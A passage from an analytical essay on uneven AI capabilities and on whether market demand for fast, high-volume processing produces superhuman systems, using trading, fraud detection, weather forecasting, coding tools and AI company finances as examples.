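Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, both above the average. With only two tests, the index is half the difference between the scores, so it fell from 1.50 to 0.91, which suggests that the newer model performs more evenly across tasks.

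The paper presents this only as an example, and it would be a mistake to read more into it. The human averages come from different groups, mathematical specialists for the first test and a broader public for the second. The mathematics competition also has only 15 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 13.2 of them correctly on average, so its successor had little room to improve on that score.

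The cut-off can create the same effect. Suppose a model scores 6 and 0 on two tasks, and the next version scores 12 and 1. The actual gap grows from 6 to 11. But with a limit of 3, the scores count as 3 and 0, then as 3 and 1, so the index falls from 1.5 to 1. As more abilities pass the limit, the index will tend to fall, making models look smoother even if the gap between their best and worst abilities is growing.

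### Is this already superintelligence?

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that people who judge AI by its best results tend to be optimistic about its abilities, and those who judge it by its worst tend to be pessimistic. Neither attitude has to follow. For instance, someone could judge AI by its best results and still be pessimistic, arguing that even these will have little effect.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, compares AI with the best humans. In his Noahpinion article *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he argues that computers were superhuman at memory and calculation long before 2022, but lacked the human abilities to handle language, recognise loose patterns and work with concepts. Large language models added those abilities at roughly human level. Systems that combine both sets of abilities can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, hold expert knowledge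 of every subject at once and work without rest, none of which a person can do.

Smith accepts that AI is jagged but says humans are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, he says, and his rabbit has better hearing, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. People took control of the planet without being better than other animals at everything. He also suspects that AI may never greatly exceed thoughtful humans at judgement and taste, because people may already be close to the best possible performance there.

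Smith's examples show that current AI is superhuman at some tasks, but an ASI must be superhuman at virtually everything. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "ASI" means. His comparison with animals is more interesting, but it works for humans because their strengths include the abilities that make the others useful, such as planning over years and learning from mistakes. A rabbit's good hearing can't replace those abilities. When Smith describes an AI that could take control of the Earth, he first adds permanent autonomy, long-term memory (on which GPT-5 scored zero), capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for AI.

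Judgement and reliability also matter in practice. If a model produces work faster than people can check it, unreliable results add to the checkers' workload. Even a gap in judgement that is small compared with everything the model does well may limit how much of its work people can use.

Individual gaps have closed quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness less than six months later. The remaining gaps are increasingly in work whose quality is slow or difficult to verify. This fits how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it is much harder to reward a good choice of research question.

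Where AI systems appear to fall short changes partly because the tests change. Smith notes that benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, concentrate on what computers could not do in 2021. Researchers have little reason to keep testing a skill that models have mastered, so new tests will always tend to reveal weaknesses. A newly found gap is therefore weak evidence that progress has stalled. How long a gap lasts is better evidence, and memory is more worrying than any puzzle by that measure because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it.

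Two theoretical papers explain why larger models might still have gaps in their abilities. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues that training concentrates on some abilities much more than others, and that a larger model will stay uneven as long as this imbalance continues. It calls for developers to redirect their training effort. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the gaps to the data. Models learn from what people write and do, which gives little direct evidence of the mental processes behind it, so abilities that leave few traces in behaviour remain unreliable. The paper calls for developers to collect new kinds of data about how people think. Neither paper treats the missing abilities as impossible for a machine, but both suggest that scale alone may not produce them.

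## Does demand for fast, large-scale data processing produce such systems?

If uneven training effort helps to explain why AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others, it matters who pays for the effort. Many organisations collect more data than their staff can read, and need answers while the data is still fresh. Perhaps these buyers brought weakly superhuman systems into being. The argument has five steps:

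1. Data arrives faster than people can read it.
2. Answers lose value with delay, so working through the backlog later is little use.
3. The cost of human work grows with volume, because twice as many documents need about twice as many readers. A program costs a lot to develop but little to run again.
4. Buyers therefore pay for machines that are faster than any person.
5. Where buyers can measure the results, suppliers also compete on accuracy, and in time they pass the human level.

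The first four steps lead only to a machine that is quick and cheap. Suppose a machine sorts letters a thousand times faster than a clerk but misreads more addresses. It is superhuman at clearing a million letters by morning but worse than a human at sorting a single letter correctly. Only the fifth step leads to a machine that is better than the clerk at both tasks.

### Why computers suit this work

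Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* lists the advantages that digital systems have over brains and that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's language models can take in several books in seconds. More computing power lets a system think faster, either by finishing each step sooner or by following many lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can move to a better computer when one is available.

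The ability to copy programs matters most for the demand hypothesis. A bank that wants a second fraud analyst as good as its best one has to find or train one, which can take years. It can copy a program in moments, along with everything the program has learned, and run thousands of copies only while there is work for them. Identical copies can also pool their experience, even just by averaging the changes that training makes to each.

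Copies of a system also share its faults. Every copy of the Go program KataGo is vulnerable to the same ring attack, so a thousand copies checking one another's moves would not provide a thousand independent checks. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but two reviewers often make different ones.

Genewein and colleagues also report an argument from Neil Lawrence that high speed could limit machines. People read and speak slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they must form compact ideas of the world to plan and communicate. A machine that can take in everything may never need such ideas, and so may not develop them. If Lawrence is right, demand for volume would favour systems that process a great deal and understand little of it. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to give large models human concepts to some degree, but they leave open whether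 that is enough.

### Trading in microseconds

Speed matters more in stock trading than in any other market. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 index jumps in Chicago, shares in funds that track the index are briefly still for sale elsewhere at the old price. The first trader to buy at that price makes an almost certain profit, and a seller who didn't cancel the offer in time loses the same amount. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the time between a request and its answer.

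Researchers had found these races hard to measure because ordinary market data records only successful orders, which leaves out the losers' attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including notices that a trader's request had arrived too late. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the shares of 350 large companies. The study counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

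The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the annual figure for stock markets worldwide at around $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion that depends mainly on how close together the attempts must be to count as a race. Other investors pay for this, because traders who post offers expect to lose some races and charge everyone slightly more to make up for it. Aquilina and colleagues calculate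 that ending the races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper by their measure.

No human could win one of these races, so the programs are superhuman at a task that depends almost entirely on speed. But the decision is simple. Aquilina and colleagues define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so "mechanical and obvious" that taking it is mainly a contest of speed. Trading firms have spent their money on microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges, and have moved their programs from software into hardware. Billions of dollars of demand have made these decisions extremely fast but not much more sophisticated.

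Other kinds of automated trading do reward better predictions, though the predictions need not be very good. Aquilina and colleagues cite the head of Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, who put the share of its trades that make money at around 51 to 52 per cent. Suppose each trade gains or loses $1, with a 51 per cent chance of a gain. The average gain is two cents a trade, and over $n$ independent trades

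$$\frac{\text{expected gain}}{\text{standard deviation}} \approx \frac{0.02\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.02\sqrt{n}$$

The ratio is 0.09 for a person who makes 20 trades a day, and more than a third of days end in a loss. It rises to 20 for a program that makes a million trades a day, which makes a losing day practically impossible. Real trades are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but volume can clearly make up for a lot of inaccuracy.

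Traders also want microsecond speed because exchanges process requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Somebody therefore profits from being first even when everybody learns the news at the same instant. Aquilina and colleagues favour frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and handles them together. Traders would then have little reason to pay for a lead of a few microseconds.

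### Advertisements, card payments and the weather

Online advertising requires decisions nearly as fast as those in the stock market. When somebody opens a web page, an exchange may auction the advertising space while the page loads, commonly giving bidders about a tenth of a second. Each bidder's program estimates how likely the visitor is to click on its advertisement and bids accordingly. *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), a paper by Google engineers, reports that a typical system makes billions of such predictions a day. People cannot bid within the time limit, so the auctions don't show whether the programs predict clicks more accurately than people would.

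Recommendation is a similar problem, and researchers have compared programs with people at it without a time limit. In *Making Sense of Recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict which jokes somebody else would find funny. A fairly simple program predicted better than strangers, friends and family did. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports a field experiment on a news website. The program attracted more clicks than the human editor when it had enough data about a reader, but the editor did better with unfamiliar readers and with breaking news. Recommendation programs can therefore be more accurate than people as well as faster, but they lose their advantage in accuracy when past data is a poor guide.

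Checking card payments for fraud means handling an enormous volume in very little time. Visa reported in 2019 that its network had carried more than 127 billion transactions in the previous year, about 4,000 a second, and that its AI had scored each one for risk in about a millisecond. If people spent one minute on each transaction, the work would need about 1.2 million full-time staff, and every shopper would have to wait that minute at the till. Visa estimated that the system prevented about $25 billion of fraud a year, but that figure does not show how well an experienced investigator would judge the same payments.

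Fraud is also rare, so even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a system catches 80 per cent of the frauds while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of genuine payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 80 frauds and about 500 genuine payments, so only 14 per cent of its alarms are correct. Banks commonly pass the most suspicious cases to investigators, who can phone the cardholder. The system reduces 100,000 payments to about 580, few enough for people to check.

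Weather forecasting allows hours instead of milliseconds, but it requires more calculation than people could do by hand in that time. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks working out a six-hour forecast for a small area by hand, and the result was badly wrong. In his 1922 book on the method, he estimated that it would take 64,000 people calculating just to keep pace with the world's weather. Forecasters later used supercomputers to run programs based on the physics of the atmosphere.

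In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a system that learned from about four decades of weather records and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecasting program, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The fifth step of the hypothesis works well here because every forecast is scored within days and all forecasters predict the same weather.

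However, GraphCast was tested against another program, and the best human forecasters also use such programs. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters at the US center, who could see the programs' output, improved on the European physics program by 5 to 15 per cent for heavy rain on the following day. These results predate GraphCast. An unaided person would be far worse than any of these systems at forecasting the weather ten days ahead, but a person who uses them may still improve the forecast.

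### A reviewer that is cheaper and makes more mistakes

Buyers don't always need the fifth step. Suppose a company has to check a large number of documents. A person earning $30 an hour takes two minutes over each one, which costs $1, and makes an error in 3 per cent of them. An AI model costs one cent a document and makes errors in 5 per cent. The full cost of a document is the price of reviewing it plus the average cost of errors. If one error costs $L$, that comes to

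$$C_{\text{person}} = 1.00 + 0.03L, \qquad C_{\text{model}} = 0.01 + 0.05L$$

The two are equal when

$$L = \frac{1.00 - 0.01}{0.05 - 0.03} = 49.50$$

| Cost of one error | Person, per document | Model, per document |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.30 | $0.51 |
| $49.50 | $2.485 | $2.485 |
| $200 | $7.00 | $10.01 |

The model is better value than the person unless an error costs more than $49.50, even though it makes two-thirds more mistakes. A shop sorting customer messages would choose the model, but a law firm looking for a clause that could stop a merger would choose the person. The model's advantage grows if the documents also lose value with every hour of delay.

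Making the model cheaper barely affects the choice. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year since 2023, but even if the model here were free, the break-even point would rise only from $49.50 to $50. Cutting its error rate from 5 to 4 per cent would double the break-even point to $99, and at 3 per cent the model would be the better buy however much an error cost. A supplier that already sells to every customer for whom errors cost little can therefore grow only by improving accuracy, which supports the fifth step.

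Even the first group of customers would pay for better accuracy. If an error costs $20, removing one percentage point of errors saves 20 cents a document, which is twenty times what the supplier charges to process it. Cutting errors below the human rate of 3 per cent also saves money, so suppliers will keep improving accuracy until the next improvement costs more to develop than customers would save.

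A company can also use the model and a person together. Suppose the model passes the tenth of the documents with its lowest confidence scores to a person, and these contain half of its errors. Review now costs an average of 11 cents a document. The model's remaining errors contribute 2.5 percentage points to the error rate and the person's contribute 0.3, for a total of 2.8 per cent, slightly below the rate for the person alone. The company then has fast, cheap and accurate review without a superhuman model, so it has less reason to pay for one. This arrangement depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is wrong, and general models often make mistakes with high confidence.

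All of this assumes that the company can count errors. To find the missed ones, somebody would have to reread the documents more carefully, at a dollar or more per document. A company that skips this check knows only the price, so its suppliers compete on price.

### What buyers pay for faster language models

Customers can pay extra for faster output from the same language model. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. On 7 February 2026, Anthropic began offering a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude* (2026) that it cost six times the normal price, $150 instead of $25 per million tokens of output, for 2.5 times the speed.

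Fast modes have since become cheaper. By November, Anthropic was charging $40 per million output tokens for the fast mode of the newer Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2's. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a price of $100 for GPT-6 Astra, and the price for the later GPT-6.2 Astra is $80. The companies do not publish how much fast output they sell, so the fall in prices could reflect lower costs or too few customers willing to pay the original premium.

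Fast processing and large-scale processing are nearly opposite products. The standard output price of GPT-6 Astra is $50 per million tokens. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, batch jobs, which can wait, cost half that and fast mode costs double, so fast mode costs four times as much as batch processing for the same model. Batch customers want throughput, the number of items processed in a given time, while fast-mode customers want low latency. A chip runs most cheaply when it works on many requests together, but each request then takes longer. Anthropic does not offer fast mode for batch jobs.

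According to Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode*, the setting runs the same model with the same capabilities, and mainly speeds up the output once the text has started. This is speed in Vinge's sense, applied to a mind that is still less broad than a human one.

In January 2026, OpenAI made the largest known purchase of fast AI computing, agreeing to add 750 megawatts of capacity from the chip maker Cerebras in stages through 2028. Cerebras puts processing and memory together on one giant chip, which avoids much of the delay of moving data. OpenAI (2026) expects people to use AI more, and for more valuable work, when it answers in real time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) attributed the $10 billion figure to unnamed sources. By June, Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026) put the deal's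 value at more than $20 billion.

The first product of this partnership traded ability for speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a smaller version of a programming model, with the smaller version writing more than 1,000 tokens a second. In August OpenAI began a limited preview of a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) acknowledges that real-time speed had until then usually meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model. For some months, demand for speed therefore favoured weaker systems. The announcement gave no price for the stronger model.

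These figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens, or 40 words, a second. People read about four words a second, so even the standard version writes ten times faster than its user can read. Extra speed is more useful when no person reads each step, as when a model searches logs during a system failure, runs a check and uses the result to choose the next one. OpenAI's engineers use the fast version this way, though they still decide which fix to apply. Cerebras also has a customer in computer security, CrowdStrike. Cerebras (2026) reports that its chips let language models inspect a large portion of companies' network traffic as it passes. This fits the first three steps of the hypothesis well, because traffic never stops and a warning is of little use after an attack has succeeded.

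Speed can also improve answers when time is limited. In 30 seconds, GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 1,600 tokens of reasoning at its standard speed and 22,500 at its higher speed. Where longer reasoning helps, the same model will do better on a timed test at the higher speed. OpenAI describes a similar effect over a longer period, with researchers who used to run experiments overnight now able to try several rounds in a working day.

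Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell fast computing, and it is better evidence of what they hope to earn than of what customers gain. Cerebras forecast an operating loss for 2026 equal to 17 to 19 per cent of its core revenue. It is still uncertain whether customers will pay enough to cover the full cost of this speed.

### Where the hypothesis fails

Much fast, large-scale processing needs no AI. The London Stock Exchange handled those 2.2 billion messages with a fixed set of rules for matching buyers and sellers, and Aquilina and colleagues guess that most computer science undergraduates could program such rules after a semester or two. The hard part is handling sudden bursts of messages without delay or breakdown. Payroll and telephone billing don't need AI either. Their programs do in seconds what would take many clerks weeks, but they don't become more capable as demand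 for them grows, because their users want the same calculation every time.

Customers who wanted fast data processing also did not commission the best-known superhuman systems. By the time DeepMind built AlphaZero, anyone could download a chess program that no human could beat, so there was no unmet demand for a better one. DeepMind used board games to test general learning methods because games have clear rules and a definite winner.

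AlphaFold met a need for accurate predictions more than fast ones. Laboratories can take months or years to work out the shape of one protein, so biologists would have welcomed even a very slow prediction program if it was reliable. Earlier programs were much faster than a laboratory, but their predictions were often too inaccurate to use. DeepMind began large-scale processing only after it had solved the accuracy problem. In 2022 it released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out in half a century.

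Demand for speed and volume is therefore neither necessary for superhuman accuracy nor enough to produce it. In all the cases where machines became more accurate than people, their answers could be checked against real outcomes. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, a laboratory determines the protein's true shape, and a forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. Commercial demand helps when it also produces this kind of feedback, as advertising does with every click. Document review, the sort of office work that companies now want to give to general models, produces far less.

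## Do markets reward specialised systems or general ones?

A company that wants a program to sort insurance claims can pay for a specialised system or adapt a general model. Suppose the specialised system costs $5 million to build and $0.001 per call, meaning each time it handles a claim. Adapting the general model costs only $50,000, mostly for connecting it to the company's records and testing it, but each call costs $0.01. The total costs of $n$ calls are

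$$C_{\text{specialised}} = 5{,}000{,}000 + 0.001n, \qquad C_{\text{general}} = 50{,}000 + 0.01n$$

and they are equal when

$$n = \frac{5{,}000{,}000 - 50{,}000}{0.01 - 0.001} = 550 \text{ million}$$

An insurer with 10,000 claims a day would need about 150 years to reach 550 million calls. At the volume Visa reported in 2019, its fraud checks would reach that number in less than two days. High-volume processing therefore favours specialised systems, and the many low-volume tasks favour general models.

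Low-volume tasks add up to a large market. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a different task that needs 10 million calls. Building a separate system for each task would cost $5.01 billion in total, while adapting one general model to all of them would cost $150 million. None of these companies would commission its own $5 million system, but together they can support a developer that spends billions on a general model.

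Falling prices also favour the general model. Suppose a company makes a million calls a day and the general model's price falls fivefold each year, the slowest rate Genewein and colleagues cite. The price per call drops from $0.01 to $0.002 after one year and to $0.0004 after two. The specialised system saves about $3.3 million in the first year and $0.4 million in the second, but from the third year it costs more to run than the general model. The savings never cover the extra $4.95 million, although at constant prices they would have done so in eighteen months. The specialised system's running costs would probably fall too, but that would not reduce the $5 million already spent on building it.

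Other changes help the specialised system. If it makes one fewer error per hundred calls and each error costs $1, the break-even point falls to about 260 million calls. A general model can also label the training examples for a small specialised one. If this cut the building cost to $500,000, the break-even point would be 50 million calls.

Companies that rent a general model also risk losing access to it, which the price per call doesn't reflect. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, recalls in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone last summer because it had no faster way to obey an order to block foreign nationals. In a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, an automation company, 47 per cent said their business would stop working properly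 if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Finance looked like a good market for a specialised language model. It has its own vocabulary and rich customers, and Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had decades of text that nobody else could train on. In March 2023 the company described a model with 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About half of the model's training text was financial and the rest was general.

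*BloombergGPT* (2023) compares its financial model mainly with three openly available general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. The financial model did well, particularly at sentiment analysis, which here means judging whether a text is good or bad news for a company. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the financial training did not weaken the model's general ability. BloombergGPT was the best model of its size on general tests, though it scored below the much larger PaLM and BLOOM.

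OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) tested it on financial tasks and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment of headlines and social media posts | 75 | 88 |
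| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial contracts | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons without any special training in finance. The testers chose their own prompts, so small differences mean little, but prompts are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. However, BERT, a far smaller language model from 2018, beat both models on the gold headlines, scoring 95 after training specifically on that task.

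*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) cites BloombergGPT as proof that models built for a domain work better in it. The evidence supports this only for models of similar size. A much stronger general model made up for its lack of financial training, and Bloomberg would have had to retrain its model at great expense to keep up with each new general model.

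Both models are now obsolete. Suppliers have moved towards giving general models access to financial data when a customer asks a question, as Anthropic did with Claude for Financial Services in 2025. Private data is still valuable under this arrangement, but its owner no longer needs to train a model on it.

### What companies buy

Translation was a large market for specialised systems, and general models have taken over much of the top end. At the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, human judges put Anthropic's general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs.

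Specialised systems are still used where a general model would be too slow or too expensive, as in stock trading and card fraud, and where the data is not language, as in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Regulation also protects some specialised systems. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025, most of them in radiology. It authorises each device for a stated use, which is easier to define for a program that looks for one kind of stroke than for one that answers any question.

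Much of the research on what companies buy comes from firms with a stake in the answer. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. About $3.5 billion of this went to products made for a single industry, such as healthcare, and $4 billion to coding tools. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) puts spending on coding alone at $34 billion in 2026, with 70 per cent going to two companies. The two coding figures may not cover the same products, so comparing them would not give a reliable growth rate.

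These categories also don't separate a product from the model inside it. An assistant for lawyers is a specialised product, but it usually runs on a general model rented from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, to which the seller adds legal databases, checks and a familiar interface. A market survey counts its sales as specialised, even though part of the money goes to the developer of the general model.

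Company accounts are better evidence than market estimates, although they describe only one seller at a time. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, reports 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. But *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) notes that users of its enterprise product who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Demand is therefore much narrower than the model's abilities. The heaviest users want it mainly to write software, although it can also discuss history and plan a holiday.

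### How games, voice search and translation helped

Some markets for specialised services, most importantly computer games, helped general AI without anybody intending it. To draw a moving scene, a chip has to do the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels many times a second, so the makers of graphics chips (GPUs) built them to do thousands of calculations at once. Neural networks need much the same arithmetic.

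In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two GPUs sold for gaming. Training took five to six days, and the network made far fewer errors than its rivals in the main contest of the time. They wrote that the GPUs' memory and how long they were willing to wait limited the network's size, and they expected better results simply from faster GPUs and more data.

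Researchers could have used ordinary processors, but at a much higher price. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with GPUs. Without gamers to buy GPUs, chip makers would have had little reason to develop them, and few universities could have afforded such experiments. That could plausibly have delayed general AI by several years.

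Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), is a closer fit to the hypothesis that demand for fast, large-scale processing produces advanced AI. Norman Jouppi and colleagues, who built it, describe its history in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech would double the computing its data centres had to do. Meeting that demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. The team designed the chip and had it running in data centres within 15 months.

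The first TPU could only run networks that other hardware had trained. Later versions could train them too, and Google now uses TPUs for its Gemini models and rents them to Anthropic. Even so, progress toward general AI would probably not have been much slower without voice search, because Google had other services that needed neural networks, including translation and search, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on GPUs. Google itself might have been delayed by a year or two.

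The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came from machine translation. Most earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the previous step's result. A text of 1,000 words took 1,000 steps in sequence, no matter how many processors were available. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google replaced these steps with attention, which compares every word with every other word. A 1,000-word text requires about a million comparisons, but none depends on another's result, so a GPU can do many at once.

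"Attention Is All You Need" presents parallel training as a main advantage of its design, the transformer. The paper's largest model set a record for English-to-German translation after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The transformer also did well at analysing English grammar, and the paper announced plans to try it on images, audio and video. A year later, OpenAI used the transformer for the first GPT.

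Translation suited this research because it had large collections of paired sentences, an automatic score and a company with hundreds of millions of users. Others were close to the same idea, since attention dated from 2014 and researchers at Facebook had published a different parallel translation model a month earlier. Without the transformer, general AI might have arrived only a year or two later, because somebody else would probably have found a design that trained in parallel.

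Meta's purchase is the weakest case of the four. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had run short of GPUs for Reels, its TikTok rival, which has to choose videos from hundreds of millions of candidates. In 2022 he ordered twice as many GPUs as Reels needed so that Meta would not run short again. He expected the next use to involve recommending content too, but Meta instead had chips to train its Llama language models when ChatGPT made them urgent. Without the order, Meta would have fallen further behind, but general AI as a whole would hardly have been delayed, because OpenAI had finished GPT-4 without Meta's help.

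In these cases, demand for specialised services contributed mostly hardware and methods that could be used for something else. The chips bought to run a superhuman recommendation program were also good for running language models, though the program itself did not turn into one.

### Coding pays for general models

By 2026 the link between specialised demand and general AI was much more direct. Companies pay for coding tools, and the developer spends the money on computing to train a better general model, which makes the coding tools worth more. Anthropic is the clearest example because its accounts are public. Its early focus on training models to code brought it many of its business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

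Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plans, writes and tests software with limited supervision. Such an agent processes far more text than a model does when chatting with a person, and most customers pay by the token. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in about $3.8 billion from metered use and $789 million from subscriptions in 2025.

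A company's operating costs equal its revenue plus its operating loss. Dividing revenue by those costs gives the share that customers paid. The revenue and losses below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | 11% |
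| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | 36% |
| First half of 2026 (unaudited) | $16,286 million | $693 million | 96% |

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work until 2025, in the hope of later sales, but customers paid for nearly all of it in the first half of 2026. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion (unaudited) in that half-year, or 55 per cent of revenue, compared with 201 per cent a year earlier. This figure covers both training models and running them for customers, so it does not show how much revenue went into training.

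The share of revenue that comes from coding is also uncertain. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54 per cent. If that share still held and Rojas's estimate of $34 billion is right, coding would bring in about $18 billion a year. Anthropic's total revenue in the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, so coding would make up roughly half of it. Both market estimates are unaudited, and the true figure could be quite different.

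The coding tool has also helped Anthropic to sell tools for other kinds of work. In January 2026 the company released a preview of Claude Cowork, which reads files, operates programs and carries out office tasks, with the code hidden from the user. Rijo reports Anthropic's claim that people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Anthropic also uses Claude to build Claude's successors. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution and that nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

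Anthropic still raises money from investors as well as from sales. In November Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees, almost nine times its computing bill for the first half of the year. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion. Anthropic therefore has plenty of money to train models even if sales disappoint for a while. But investors paid $83 a share because they had seen coding revenue grow, so the money it raises from them also depends on sales.

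Anthropic's growth may be slowing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, all unaudited. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but rose by less than half in the third. The article considers whether demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to chips, data centres and other infrastructure over the coming decades, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). That is eleven years' revenue even at October's annual rate of $81 billion, which is also unaudited. Programmers alone are unlikely to pay for it, so the company needs people in other occupations to buy as eagerly.

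### Reliability and slow adaptation

Whether they will depends on more than what the models can do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued this in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. His talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides the spread of a technology into four stages, with software as the example:

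1. Models become more capable.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn to work with the products. Programmers first accepted whatever code the model wrote, then developed more careful methods.
4. Organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Businesses might, for example, write their own software instead of buying it.

Narayanan thinks the fourth stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. He compares it to the adoption of electricity in factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory alone, which brought little benefit. It took them about 40 years to make use of being able to send electricity wherever it was needed, rearrange the factory around the assembly line, and change how they hired and trained workers. He expects AI agents to disappoint companies that treat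 them as direct replacements for employees.

Reliability is one obstacle to using general agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents gave the same results when they repeated a task, coped with small changes to it and could tell when they were likely to be wrong. Newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable. A bank can use an agent that handles 95 per cent of requests correctly only if the bank can identify the 5 per cent the agent gets wrong. A specialised program with a short list of possible actions is easier to check.

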